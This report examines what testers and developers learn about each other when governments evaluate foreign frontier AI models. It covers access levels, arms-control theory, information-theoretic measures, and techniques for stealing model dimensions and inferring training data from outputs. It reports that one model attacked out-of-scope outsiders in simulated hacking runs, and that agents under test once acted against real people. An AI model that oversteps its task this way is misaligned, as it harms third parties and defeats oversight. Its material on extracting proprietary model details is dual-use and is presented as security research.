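# What testers and developers learn about each other when frontier AI models are evaluated across borders

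## Who tests foreign frontier models, and what access they get

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A few companies build them, most of them American or Chinese. Since late 2023, several governments have set up institutes that test these models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network unaided or helping someone make a biological weapon. Few countries have a frontier developer, so much of this testing is done on foreign models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tests American models, sometimes before their public release and with some of their safeguards switched off.

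Both sides learn something from a test like that. The tester learns what the model can do, and perhaps something about how the developer made it. The host, meaning the developer that gives access or the state where the developer is based, learns which dangers worry the tester, because the tester has to ask about a danger to measure it. What each side reveals may matter little between close allies, but between states that distrust each other, how much each would reveal could determine whether testing happens at all.

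The intelligence yield of an evaluation is what one side learns about the other through it. The marginal yield is the part that side could not have learned from published documents, from using the product as a paying customer, or from its other means of collection, including spying. Anyone deciding whether to allow a test should care about the marginal yield, which can be far smaller than the total. For example, if a tester finds that a model solves nine in ten problems on a public benchmark, and the developer publishes the same score at release a few weeks later, the tester has only learned the score a few weeks early.

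Some results go beyond what a customer could find. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes OpenAI's safety tests, reports that AISI's evaluations suggested the length of task the model can handle without reasoning first may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer a setting in which the model answers that way. Anyone could read this result once the card was published, so the extra knowledge a tester gains from access shrinks with time. A state with good spies also gains less from a test than a state with none, and outsiders can seldom tell how much a government already knew.

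### The testers and their agreements

AISI is a directorate of the UK's science and technology ministry. According to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. All its early access to unreleased models is voluntary. AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Access also depends on the company's government allowing it. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, though access resumed after 17 days.

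Developers have voluntarily given AISI a fair amount of access. AISI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* provides for deeper work between AISI and the company, which has its head office in London and an American parent. Google DeepMind (2025) also described a research partnership that includes methods for monitoring a model's reasoning. On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which gives results for two OpenAI models that AISI had tested with their cyber safeguards disabled.

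The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its work on unreleased models is mostly domestic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records that Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, which gave the centre access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

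CAISI's 2025 mandate includes looking for security flaws and hidden "backdoors" in adversaries' AI systems, according to Hurel and colleagues. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but nearly all of its published record carries the old name. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's. When a tester publishes nothing, its own government keeps any marginal yield from the tests, and outsiders lose their main way of judging how large that yield was.

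The European Union relies on a law, the AI Act, under which the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, including those that foreign companies sell in the European market. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice agree to give independent outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and enough time to evaluate it. Those evaluators need not be EU officials, so a good part of what the EU learns presumably comes from documents rather than from using the models itself.

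Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have bodies modelled on AISI, often set up with British help. Several national institutes also run their tests on Inspect, a software framework that Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit to AISI. Because Inspect is open source, a developer can study much of the testers' tooling without hosting a test, so it learns less that is new when it does host one.

Private evaluators deal directly with developers. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own aims, METR measures how much substantial work a model can do alone, Irregular tests hacking ability, and the nonprofit SecureBio tests biological knowledge. Some of this work also crosses borders, since Apollo is one of the firms that formed around AISI in Britain. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*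 that a firm that reviews several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. The same risk must apply to AISI, which has seen how the safeguards of at least two competing companies work.

### Three levels of access

How much a tester can learn depends first on its access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access (to the model itself, to information about the model, and to time for testing) and combine them into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the levels below it.

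A "helpful-only" version of a model is a copy without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A checkpoint is a copy saved during training. Safety classifiers are separate filters that scan a model's inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning a model means training it a little further on new data. Activations are the numbers inside the network while it works on an input, and gradients show how the output would shift if those numbers or the model's settings changed.

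| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer tells the tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Ask questions and read answers before release; read raw reasoning traces; use checkpoints and helpful-only versions; turn safety classifiers on and off | The system prompt; topics included in and excluded from the training data; how the safety filters work and how well; brief assertions about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
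| AL2, grey-box | See the probability of each output token; change how the model picks its words; fine-tune on the tester's own data; see the classifiers' responses | Tool configurations and run-time settings; detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | Read and alter activations, gradients and raw scores; fine-tune towards any goal; inspect the classifiers directly | A detailed breakdown of the training data and how the developer curated it; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

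The names of the access levels are a poor guide to intelligence yield. AL1, the lowest level, is called "black-box" access, but it includes more than customers get. Testers see the model's final answers, which show what it can do and which anyone can buy once the model is on sale. They also see the raw reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes while it works on a problem. Developers often hide that text from customers or show only a summary. AL1 also includes the helpful-only version, which no customer gets, and the architecture of the safety filters. Much of the marginal yield may therefore come from the lowest level of access.

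At AL2 the tester sees token probabilities, the odds that the model gave to each word or piece of a word. Evaluators want these so they can estimate how often a model would do something without sampling it thousands of times. But an analyst can also use them to work out internal dimensions of the network, which the developer may regard as a trade secret.

The literature uses "white-box access" for two different arrangements. Hurel and colleagues define it as full access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), architecture, training data and development documents. For Charnock and colleagues, it can be access through an interface that exposes activations and gradients while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A tester with a copy of the weights can run and retrain the model indefinitely, while one with an interface keeps only its notes once the account closes. A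 determined tester might, however, use the interface to reconstruct some of the weights. Any agreement that promises "white-box access" would need to specify which arrangement it means.

Companies guard training data most closely. As of January 2026, no frontier company appeared to have told outside evaluators more about it than the AL1 items, such as which topics it had left out. No outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model either. Overall, access fell between AL1 and AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic had shown AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, along with known vulnerabilities and details of safeguard architecture, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, compared with the 20 business days in the Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that these findings rest on public information. Evaluators working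 in classified settings could have deeper access that isn't publicly known.

### One evaluation, from agreement to report

Several outside organisations tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. AISI's part in the testing shows how a cross-border evaluation works and who sees what.

Before testing begins, the tester and developer agree on terms, usually through non-disclosure agreements and rules of engagement. The developer can add technical controls, such as accounts that expire and logs of who connected and what they did. The developer already learns something about the tester at this stage, because a tester who asks for the hacking filters to be removed reveals an interest in hacking.

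OpenAI gave testers different kinds of access to Astra. AISI explains in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that it had the model before release with its cyber classifiers turned off. It could also read the raw reasoning. Apollo had three days of access and could see the reasoning on two of them. Because Apollo had never had access to the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of a model older than Sol. SecureBio received helpful-only checkpoints and two versions with safeguards. OpenAI knew what access all the testers had, while each tester knew its own.

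AISI wrote a new evaluation, modelled on recent incidents, to test whether Astra would leave a difficult hacking exercise and attack outsiders, for instance by slipping malicious code into a software project that other people rely on. In the exercise, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real systems were at risk. AISI also ran an existing set of tests on whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research.

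Both sides can end up with a record of the test. As long as a model stays on the developer's servers, every prompt goes there, including the text of the tester's scenarios. A developer that stored this traffic could reconstruct most of the test. The agreement between the two sets what the developer may store or read, and this is probably the most important clause for a tester with secrets. The tester can keep the model's responses, including the reasoning traces. AISI now also monitors its evaluations in real time, one of the changes described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which followed an incident in which agents under test acted against real people.

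The findings go to the developer, and in this case they were specific enough to act on. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Others in government may also see the findings. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, when it built its harder hacking tests, so the agency probably saw the results.

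The version a company ships may still differ from the one the tester saw. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and that outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that its repairs had worked.

Publication comes last. OpenAI included a summary of AISI's results in the system card on release day, and AISI published its own article and a longer testing report on 28 September. Before publication, a developer can ask for redactions, and a non-disclosure agreement may determine what the tester can publish. Readers get success rates, a description of the set-up and a few examples, but not the full record of prompts and reasoning that the developer and tester may hold. Foreign governments can read the summary for free and without disclosing anything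 in return.

### Ally, regulator, rival

Nearly everything above comes from cases where the tester and the developer belong to allied states. The developer consents to the tests, and it shows the tester its safeguards in detail because it expects help in return, mostly in finding holes in them. AISI is careful to stay in this helping role, and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements for developers. The arrangement's weakness is that either the developer or its government can end it.

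A regulator can demand access from a company that wants to sell in its market, so the company has reason to hand over what the rules require and little more. The host learns less from testing about a regulator's concerns than about an ally's, because a regulator has to publish them. The Code of Practice covers four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company later tested on one of these learns about the regulator's method but hardly anything new about its priorities.

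Countries also test models from rival countries, so far mainly without asking the developers. AISI reports that it evaluated two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their hacking ability similar to that of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both models have downloadable weights, so a tester can run them on its own machines, with deeper access than any ally has had to a closed American model, and the developer sees none of the prompts. The tester learns nothing from the weights that any other downloader could not, and the developer learns almost nothing from the test until the tester publishes.

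There is almost no public record of a rival testing a closed, unreleased model with the host's permission. Tests by allies are an imperfect substitute. They overstate what a rival could learn, because an ally gets more access than a rival would. But they also understate what a rival would try to learn, because an ally has little reason to use a safety test to study how the model was built, and a rival would have a strong reason to do so.

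## What theory and expert judgement predict about leakage

There are hardly any tests between rivals to observe, so this section starts with arms control, where political scientists have studied a similar problem for much longer. States that agree to limit their weapons need to check on each other, but checking gives inspectors a chance to spy. More recently, AI researchers and security specialists have tried to judge which parts of AI testing would leak the most information.

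### The trade-off between transparency and security

Rival states could save much of their military spending by agreeing to build less, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state could dispel the fear by letting inspectors in. The problem, they argue, is that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help their own side in a war or an arms race.

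Their argument rests on a mathematical model with two states, one that could arm in secret and one that monitors it. The monitor offers concessions in return for restraint, and withdraws them if it catches the other state cheating. The other state keeps to the agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret weapons programme costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and success is worth G more than the punishment for cheating. The left-hand side is the reward the cheat expects to lose. S is the value the agreement creates, all of which the monitor could offer as a reward, τ is the chance that the monitor spots a programme that hasn't yet succeeded, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. Better detection raises the left-hand side, so for any given temptation, no agreement can hold if detection is below some minimum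 level. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum amount that inspection can reveal, called the security requirement. The more the monitor sees, the better it would do in a conflict, and past some point it gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state foresees this and refuses to open up that far. An agreement is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. If inspection revealed nothing useful in a conflict, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open up further without weakening its position.

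If the monitor's spies and satellites already detect cheating well enough, the agreement needs no inspectors. In the theory, the harm from inspection is therefore its marginal yield, meaning how much better the monitor would do in a conflict with inspectors than without them.

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases suggest how this could happen in AI testing. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office in charge of hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons. A tester could make the same mistake with a developer that refuses access, since the developer may only be protecting trade secrets.

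In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly for fear that they would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", as the minister in charge of the navy put it, and lead France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. A developer whose model is weaker than its rivals believe has a similar reason to keep testers out.

The most encouraging case is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. This could have missed some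 cheating, but both governments came to see the risk to their secrets as mild. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends partly on what the inspectors' instruments report, which negotiators can change.

In principle, a neutral inspector that reported only whether a state had complied would avoid the trade-off. But both sides would have to trust it, and the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN commission that inspected Iraq. An international AI evaluator would face the same suspicion.

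Solving the leakage problem might not be enough to get rivals to negotiate. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal, and that they don't seem to be today. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), finds that domestic political upheavals, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible.

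### How well the theory fits AI models

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why some technologies are harder to inspect safely than others. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might come across. The paper examines 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, some in more than one period.

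| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on spying or on restricted inspections |
| **Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear fuel: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

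Inspections reveal less about a country's other capabilities when the inspected technology has few uses. Inspectors in a nuclear plant, for example, learn little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no wider risk to national security.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone", and they expect AI to fall into it. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI unless inspectors can see its inner workings, and states will refuse that access because the same technology will be used in so much else. This forecast goes beyond their data, because AI isn't one of the 24 technologies and they deliberately left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, which covers much of what AI does for an army. They were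 also forecasting what would happen to limits on military AI, whereas a safety test needn't enforce any limit.

The first half of Coe and Vaynman's argument fits AI models only partly. A model that helps a company find holes in its own software can also help an army find holes in someone else's, but a capability test doesn't have to establish who will use the model or for what. If the model breaks into a test network, the tester knows it has that ability, whoever uses it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the tester may not have found the right prompts or tools. Certifying that a model lacks an ability therefore takes more access than showing that it has one, so the minimum access in their theory is higher for a tester who has to declare a model safe.

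The second half fits less well, at least for tests through an interface. An inspector at an arms factory walks past other weapons, but a tester who sends questions to a model on the developer's servers sees only the answers, which reveal little about the host's army or the rest of its economy. The secrets most at risk are about the model itself, such as its training data and methods. Researchers have recovered some design details from outputs alone, so an interface doesn't remove the risk. But unlike a missile inspector, a tester who gets a copy of the weights has the whole product. The danger to the host probably jumps when the tester receives weights or training data, and grows much more slowly with each extra week of questions.

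Neither theory accounts for the secrets a tester gives away. In Coe and Vaynman's main model, only the inspected state exposes anything. They report similar results when both states can arm and be monitored, but that version still leaves out an inspector who reveals secrets by asking questions. To cover AI testing, the theory would need another maximum, for how much the tester can safely reveal. A tester that withheld its most sensitive questions would protect its secrets, but it would learn less about the dangers that worry it most.

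For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states agree on behaviour instead of capabilities, and monitor the effects of each other's actions. That would avoid most of the leakage, but a state could respond only after the damage was done, and tests before release exist largely to prevent such damage.

### Measuring what a test adds

Information theory offers a way to put a number on marginal yield. Its standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no question to which someone assigns probability p, entropy is

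H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the unit is the bit. Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it equals 1 bit, and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. The marginal yield of a test is the uncertainty that remains after public sources, minus the uncertainty that remains after the test as well.

Suppose a government wants to know whether a foreign model can take over a company's network unaided. It initially puts the probability at 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Public evidence, such as results for the developer's earlier models, raises its estimate to 80% and cuts the uncertainty to 0.72 bits. Then the model passes a private test, which raises the estimate to 98% and cuts the uncertainty to 0.14 bits. The government's uncertainty has fallen by 0.86 bits in total, but only 0.58 bits of that came from the test.

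The same test result gives fewer bits of information to a state that already knows more. If capable models pass a test 98% of the time and incapable ones 8% of the time, a pass would raise a state's estimate of the probability that a model is capable from 80% to 98%. If the state's spies had already brought its estimate to 95%, a pass would raise it above 99% but reduce the state's uncertainty by only about 0.25 bits.

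A single result can also increase uncertainty. If a disappointing test took the government from 80% back to 50%, its uncertainty would rise by 0.28 bits, although it would have learned something important. Before a test, it is sensible to use the average reduction in uncertainty over all possible results, which is never negative. The government expects a pass with 80% probability. A fail would lower its estimate to 8% and leave 0.40 bits of uncertainty. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives an expected yield of 0.53 bits.

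A test's value to a decision-maker depends on whether the result could change the decision, which bits don't measure. Suppose the government can spend £10 million on defences that would prevent a £30 million loss if the model has the ability. If it thought the chance of that was 80%, it would buy them without any test. If the model failed the test, the expected loss would be only £2.4 million, so the government would skip the defences and save £7.6 million on average. It expects a fail one time in five, so the test is worth about £1.5 million. If the possible loss were £200 million instead, the expected loss after a fail would still be £16 million. The government would then buy the defences whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing for this decision, even though it would still yield 0.53 bits.

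What a tester learns about a model's design varies just as much in usefulness per bit. Learning which of eight training methods a developer used takes at most 3 bits, and it could save a rival months of experiments. The transcripts of a long evaluation may contain many millions of bits, most of them useless to an engineer.

Outsiders can rarely do these sums for a real government, but the sums show that anyone who claims a test gave a rival valuable information needs to say what the rival already knew and what it could now do differently.

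### Where experts expect leaks

Without such measurements, the main alternative is expert judgement. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four risks of joint safety work between states such as the US and China. Such work could advance frontier AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a rival an opening to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

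They judged two areas most suitable for cooperation. One is shared protocols, such as common standards for reporting incidents. They rated the risk as minimal on all four counts because the work mostly involves writing down what everyone knows. The other is research on verification, meaning ways to confirm existing claims about an AI system. The risk there is also mostly minimal, though inspectors in a data centre could learn details of its hardware and security.

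Bucknall and colleagues judged evaluations and shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters, harder to cooperate on. They rated evaluations as a moderate risk for exposing sensitive information and between minimal and moderate for the other three risks. Writing a good test for biological weapons or hacking takes specialist knowledge, which a partner could learn. Evaluators also develop techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, and these can improve a rival's models too. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" helped with testing and was later included in the standing instructions of some commercial models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to track their progress.

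These ratings mostly concern states that develop evaluation methods together. Bucknall and colleagues mention only briefly that a rival with access to a model would have greater opportunity to do harm, though they doubt it could do so completely undetected. The ratings probably understate the risk of giving a rival pre-release access.

Their distinction between verification and evaluation suggests a way to limit leakage. If a developer claims its model scores below some threshold, and the tester receives only a yes or no, the answer carries at most one bit of information. The missile sensor worked on much the same principle. But the tester would lose the transcripts, and with them most of its chances of noticing a danger it hadn't thought to ask about.

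A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has produced the most detailed ratings of what different kinds of access give away. Hurel and colleagues drew on three online workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all. They distinguish seven kinds of security risk, plus the use of a model to cause real-world harm as a possible outcome. Several are ordinary computer security problems, such as stolen passwords and accounts that stay open too long. The two that matter most for intelligence yield are model theft, in which an adversary gets a working copy of the model, and capability reconstruction, in which it learns enough about the process to build something similar. Theft includes distillation, since a model trained on another's answers can become a partial copy.

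The taskforce rated each combination of access and risk "high" if the attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" if the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" if its contribution is indirect or limited.

| What the tester can reach | Model theft | Capability reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Medium | Low |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium |
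| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | Not rated |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | Not rated | Not rated |
| Training data | Not rated | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium |
| Tools and software around the model | Not rated | Not rated |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low |

If these ratings are right, a rival would learn little about how to build a model from only asking the model questions, but could learn a great deal from seeing its training data. Developers seem to agree, since they guard that data closely. The medium rating for evaluation results is less obvious. Hurel and colleagues explain that these results show what a developer's models can do and how its work is progressing, so giving a rival internal test reports may tell it more than letting it run a few tests of its own.

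The rating for queries needs the most caution because it covers final answers, token probabilities and raw reasoning traces together, which differ widely in how much additional information they reveal. The ratings are only ranks, so nobody can add them up or convert them into bits.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, expect to revise them, and say some of the threats are still hypothetical. Their tables are inconsistent in at least one place. One lists capability reconstruction among the risks of access to a model's configuration, but the matrix leaves that combination unrated. Most of their real-world examples don't involve evaluators. They cite a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets as an example of reconstruction. Their closest example to a leak through testing is from 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers and the full weights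 soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops. This doesn't make the ratings wrong, and developers know best which details would help a competitor. But the taskforce considered only testers that were private evaluation companies or independent researchers. A foreign government could combine what it learned from a test with intercepted messages or stolen documents, so a "low" rating for a small evaluation firm may not hold for a state.

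All seven risks also fall mainly on the developer. The matrix has no column for what a developer could learn about the tester, although Bucknall and colleagues see much of the danger in evaluations there. This is a large omission for a government deciding whether to test a rival's model.

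## Experiments on recovering a model's design from its outputs

Researchers have tested some of these expert judgements by experiment. Several teams have tried to work out how developers built their closed models, using only the commercial service that any customer can buy. A foreign tester could repeat everything these teams did, but so could a state that never asked for a test, so whatever the methods reveal about a released model isn't marginal yield. These methods matter more before release, or when a tester sees details that customers don't.

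### Measuring a model's width

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, that represents the text so far. It multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The length of the hidden vector is the model's hidden dimension, or width, which is a rough guide to the model's size. The width is usually a few thousand, while a vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens.

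In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this mismatch to measure the width of closed models. Suppose a model knows five words and has a hidden vector of only two numbers. The fixed matrix also holds two numbers for each word. To score a word, the model multiplies the vector's first number by the word's first number, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the results.

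| Word | Fixed numbers | Score after prompt A, hidden vector (1, 2) | Score after prompt B, hidden vector (3, 1) | Score after prompt C, hidden vector (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| fish | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| cow | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | −4 |

An outsider sees only the scores, but can work out from them that every score after prompt C is twice the score after prompt A minus the score after prompt B. The scores after any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two columns, because the model has only two hidden numbers that can vary. The outsider can count the independent columns and conclude that the width is two.

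If W is the fixed matrix and the columns of H are the hidden vectors for n prompts, the table of scores is Q = WH. The number of independent columns in Q, called its rank, can't exceed the width h. It equals h once the prompts are numerous and varied enough, provided W has rank h. In practice, rounding errors make every column look slightly independent. Analysts therefore compute the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and look for the point where they suddenly drop. On six open models of known width, this method came within one of the correct width for five. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but in effect uses only 757 dimensions.

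No commercial service gave customers the full list of scores. OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a "logit bias" to any token. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already most likely. They then read off the values, subtracted the bias, and moved on to the next four. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models.

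| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths, but asked the team not to publish the last two. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently measured a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They used nearly 6,000 outputs to estimate a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the estimate. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, but gpt-3.5-turbo could have had many more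 if it was a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Like Finlayson and colleagues, a rival state would have a plausible number but nobody to confirm it.

### Why the method stops at the last layer

The same scores also reveal most of the fixed matrix, the model's last layer, but they can't reveal it exactly. If someone doubled every fixed number in the toy model and halved every hidden vector, the scores would stay the same, so an outsider couldn't tell the two versions apart. Carlini and colleagues recovered the layer almost perfectly for ada and babbage, apart from this kind of ambiguity.

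The last layer holds a small share of a model's parameters. In LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it holds about 262 million of the 65 billion, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to steal the layer before it.

Later work suggests that recovering more would be expensive at best. Most models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last step, which forces the scores onto the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse. Finding that ellipse would remove much of the remaining ambiguity. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that the necessary queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. By a rough extrapolation, computing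 the ellipse for the largest of these models would then take thousands of years.

The layers beneath a model's last layer may be impossible to recover from its outputs. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built small artificial networks and looked for ones with different internals but identical outputs. In one network, the outputs left 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in a matrix undetermined, and a layer with 34 units behaved exactly like one with 32. An outsider can only learn about the parts of a network that the inputs exercise. A production model may exercise more of its network than these small ones did, so the experiments explain the obstacle to recovery but don't prove that it is insurmountable.

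### How providers responded, and what customers can still see

Carlini's team warned the affected companies in December 2023, according to their blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which shares its title with their paper. Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combine log-probabilities with a logit bias. This made the attack more expensive but still possible, since an attacker can work out the scores by trying different biases and seeing which token ranks first. Anthropic did not need to change its interface because it had never offered a logit bias.

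Providers can also tamper with the scores. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding fake dimensions full of random noise. A host that distrusts its tester could do the same, so a tester can't be sure that the width it measures is real. Plain noise seems to protect less. In Khilar's toy model, it blurred the last layer, but the width remained readable at every noise level. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes more targeted changes to the scores, meant to defeat the rank calculation without making the model less useful.

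The mathematics still applies to almost every current model, because nearly all end in the same kind of layer. But customers now see far fewer scores. According to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities in autumn 2025, and only for a handful of models. According to later posts in a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, requests to some GPT-5 models were rejected on the grounds that they were reasoning models, while GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned at least some log-probabilities with reasoning switched off. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for developers, says only that the available settings can differ between models. Nobody seems to have published a measured width for a current flagship model.

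### Clues about training data

Developers guard their training data closely, but many publish a file that depends on it, the tokenizer. This program splits text into tokens, and companies often release it so that customers can estimate their bills. Most tokenizers are built by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair in a large sample of text, so the order of the merges reflects what was common in that sample. For example, the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joined a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the sample contained a lot of computer code.

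Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned such clues into percentages. Suppose that one pair appears 9 times per page of English and once per page of code, while another appears 3 times per page of English and 5 times per page of code. If the tokenizer merged the second pair first, and code made up a share *a* of the sample, then

3(1 − *a*) + 5*a* ≥ 9(1 − *a*) + *a*

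so code made up at least 60% of it. Each further merge adds more limits of this kind, and thousands of them together leave little room for doubt. Because the researchers have to estimate the frequencies from their own text, they let the solution break some of the limits slightly and look for the mixture that breaks them least.

They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures, 100 for each type of mixture. For mixtures of ten languages, the typical error in a language's share was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 12 for random guesses. For mixtures of five kinds of source, such as books and web pages, the error was 1.3 points. When they estimated frequencies from Wikipedia for tokenizers trained on general web text, the error for ten languages rose to 1.7 points, still accurate enough to reveal a developer's broad priorities.

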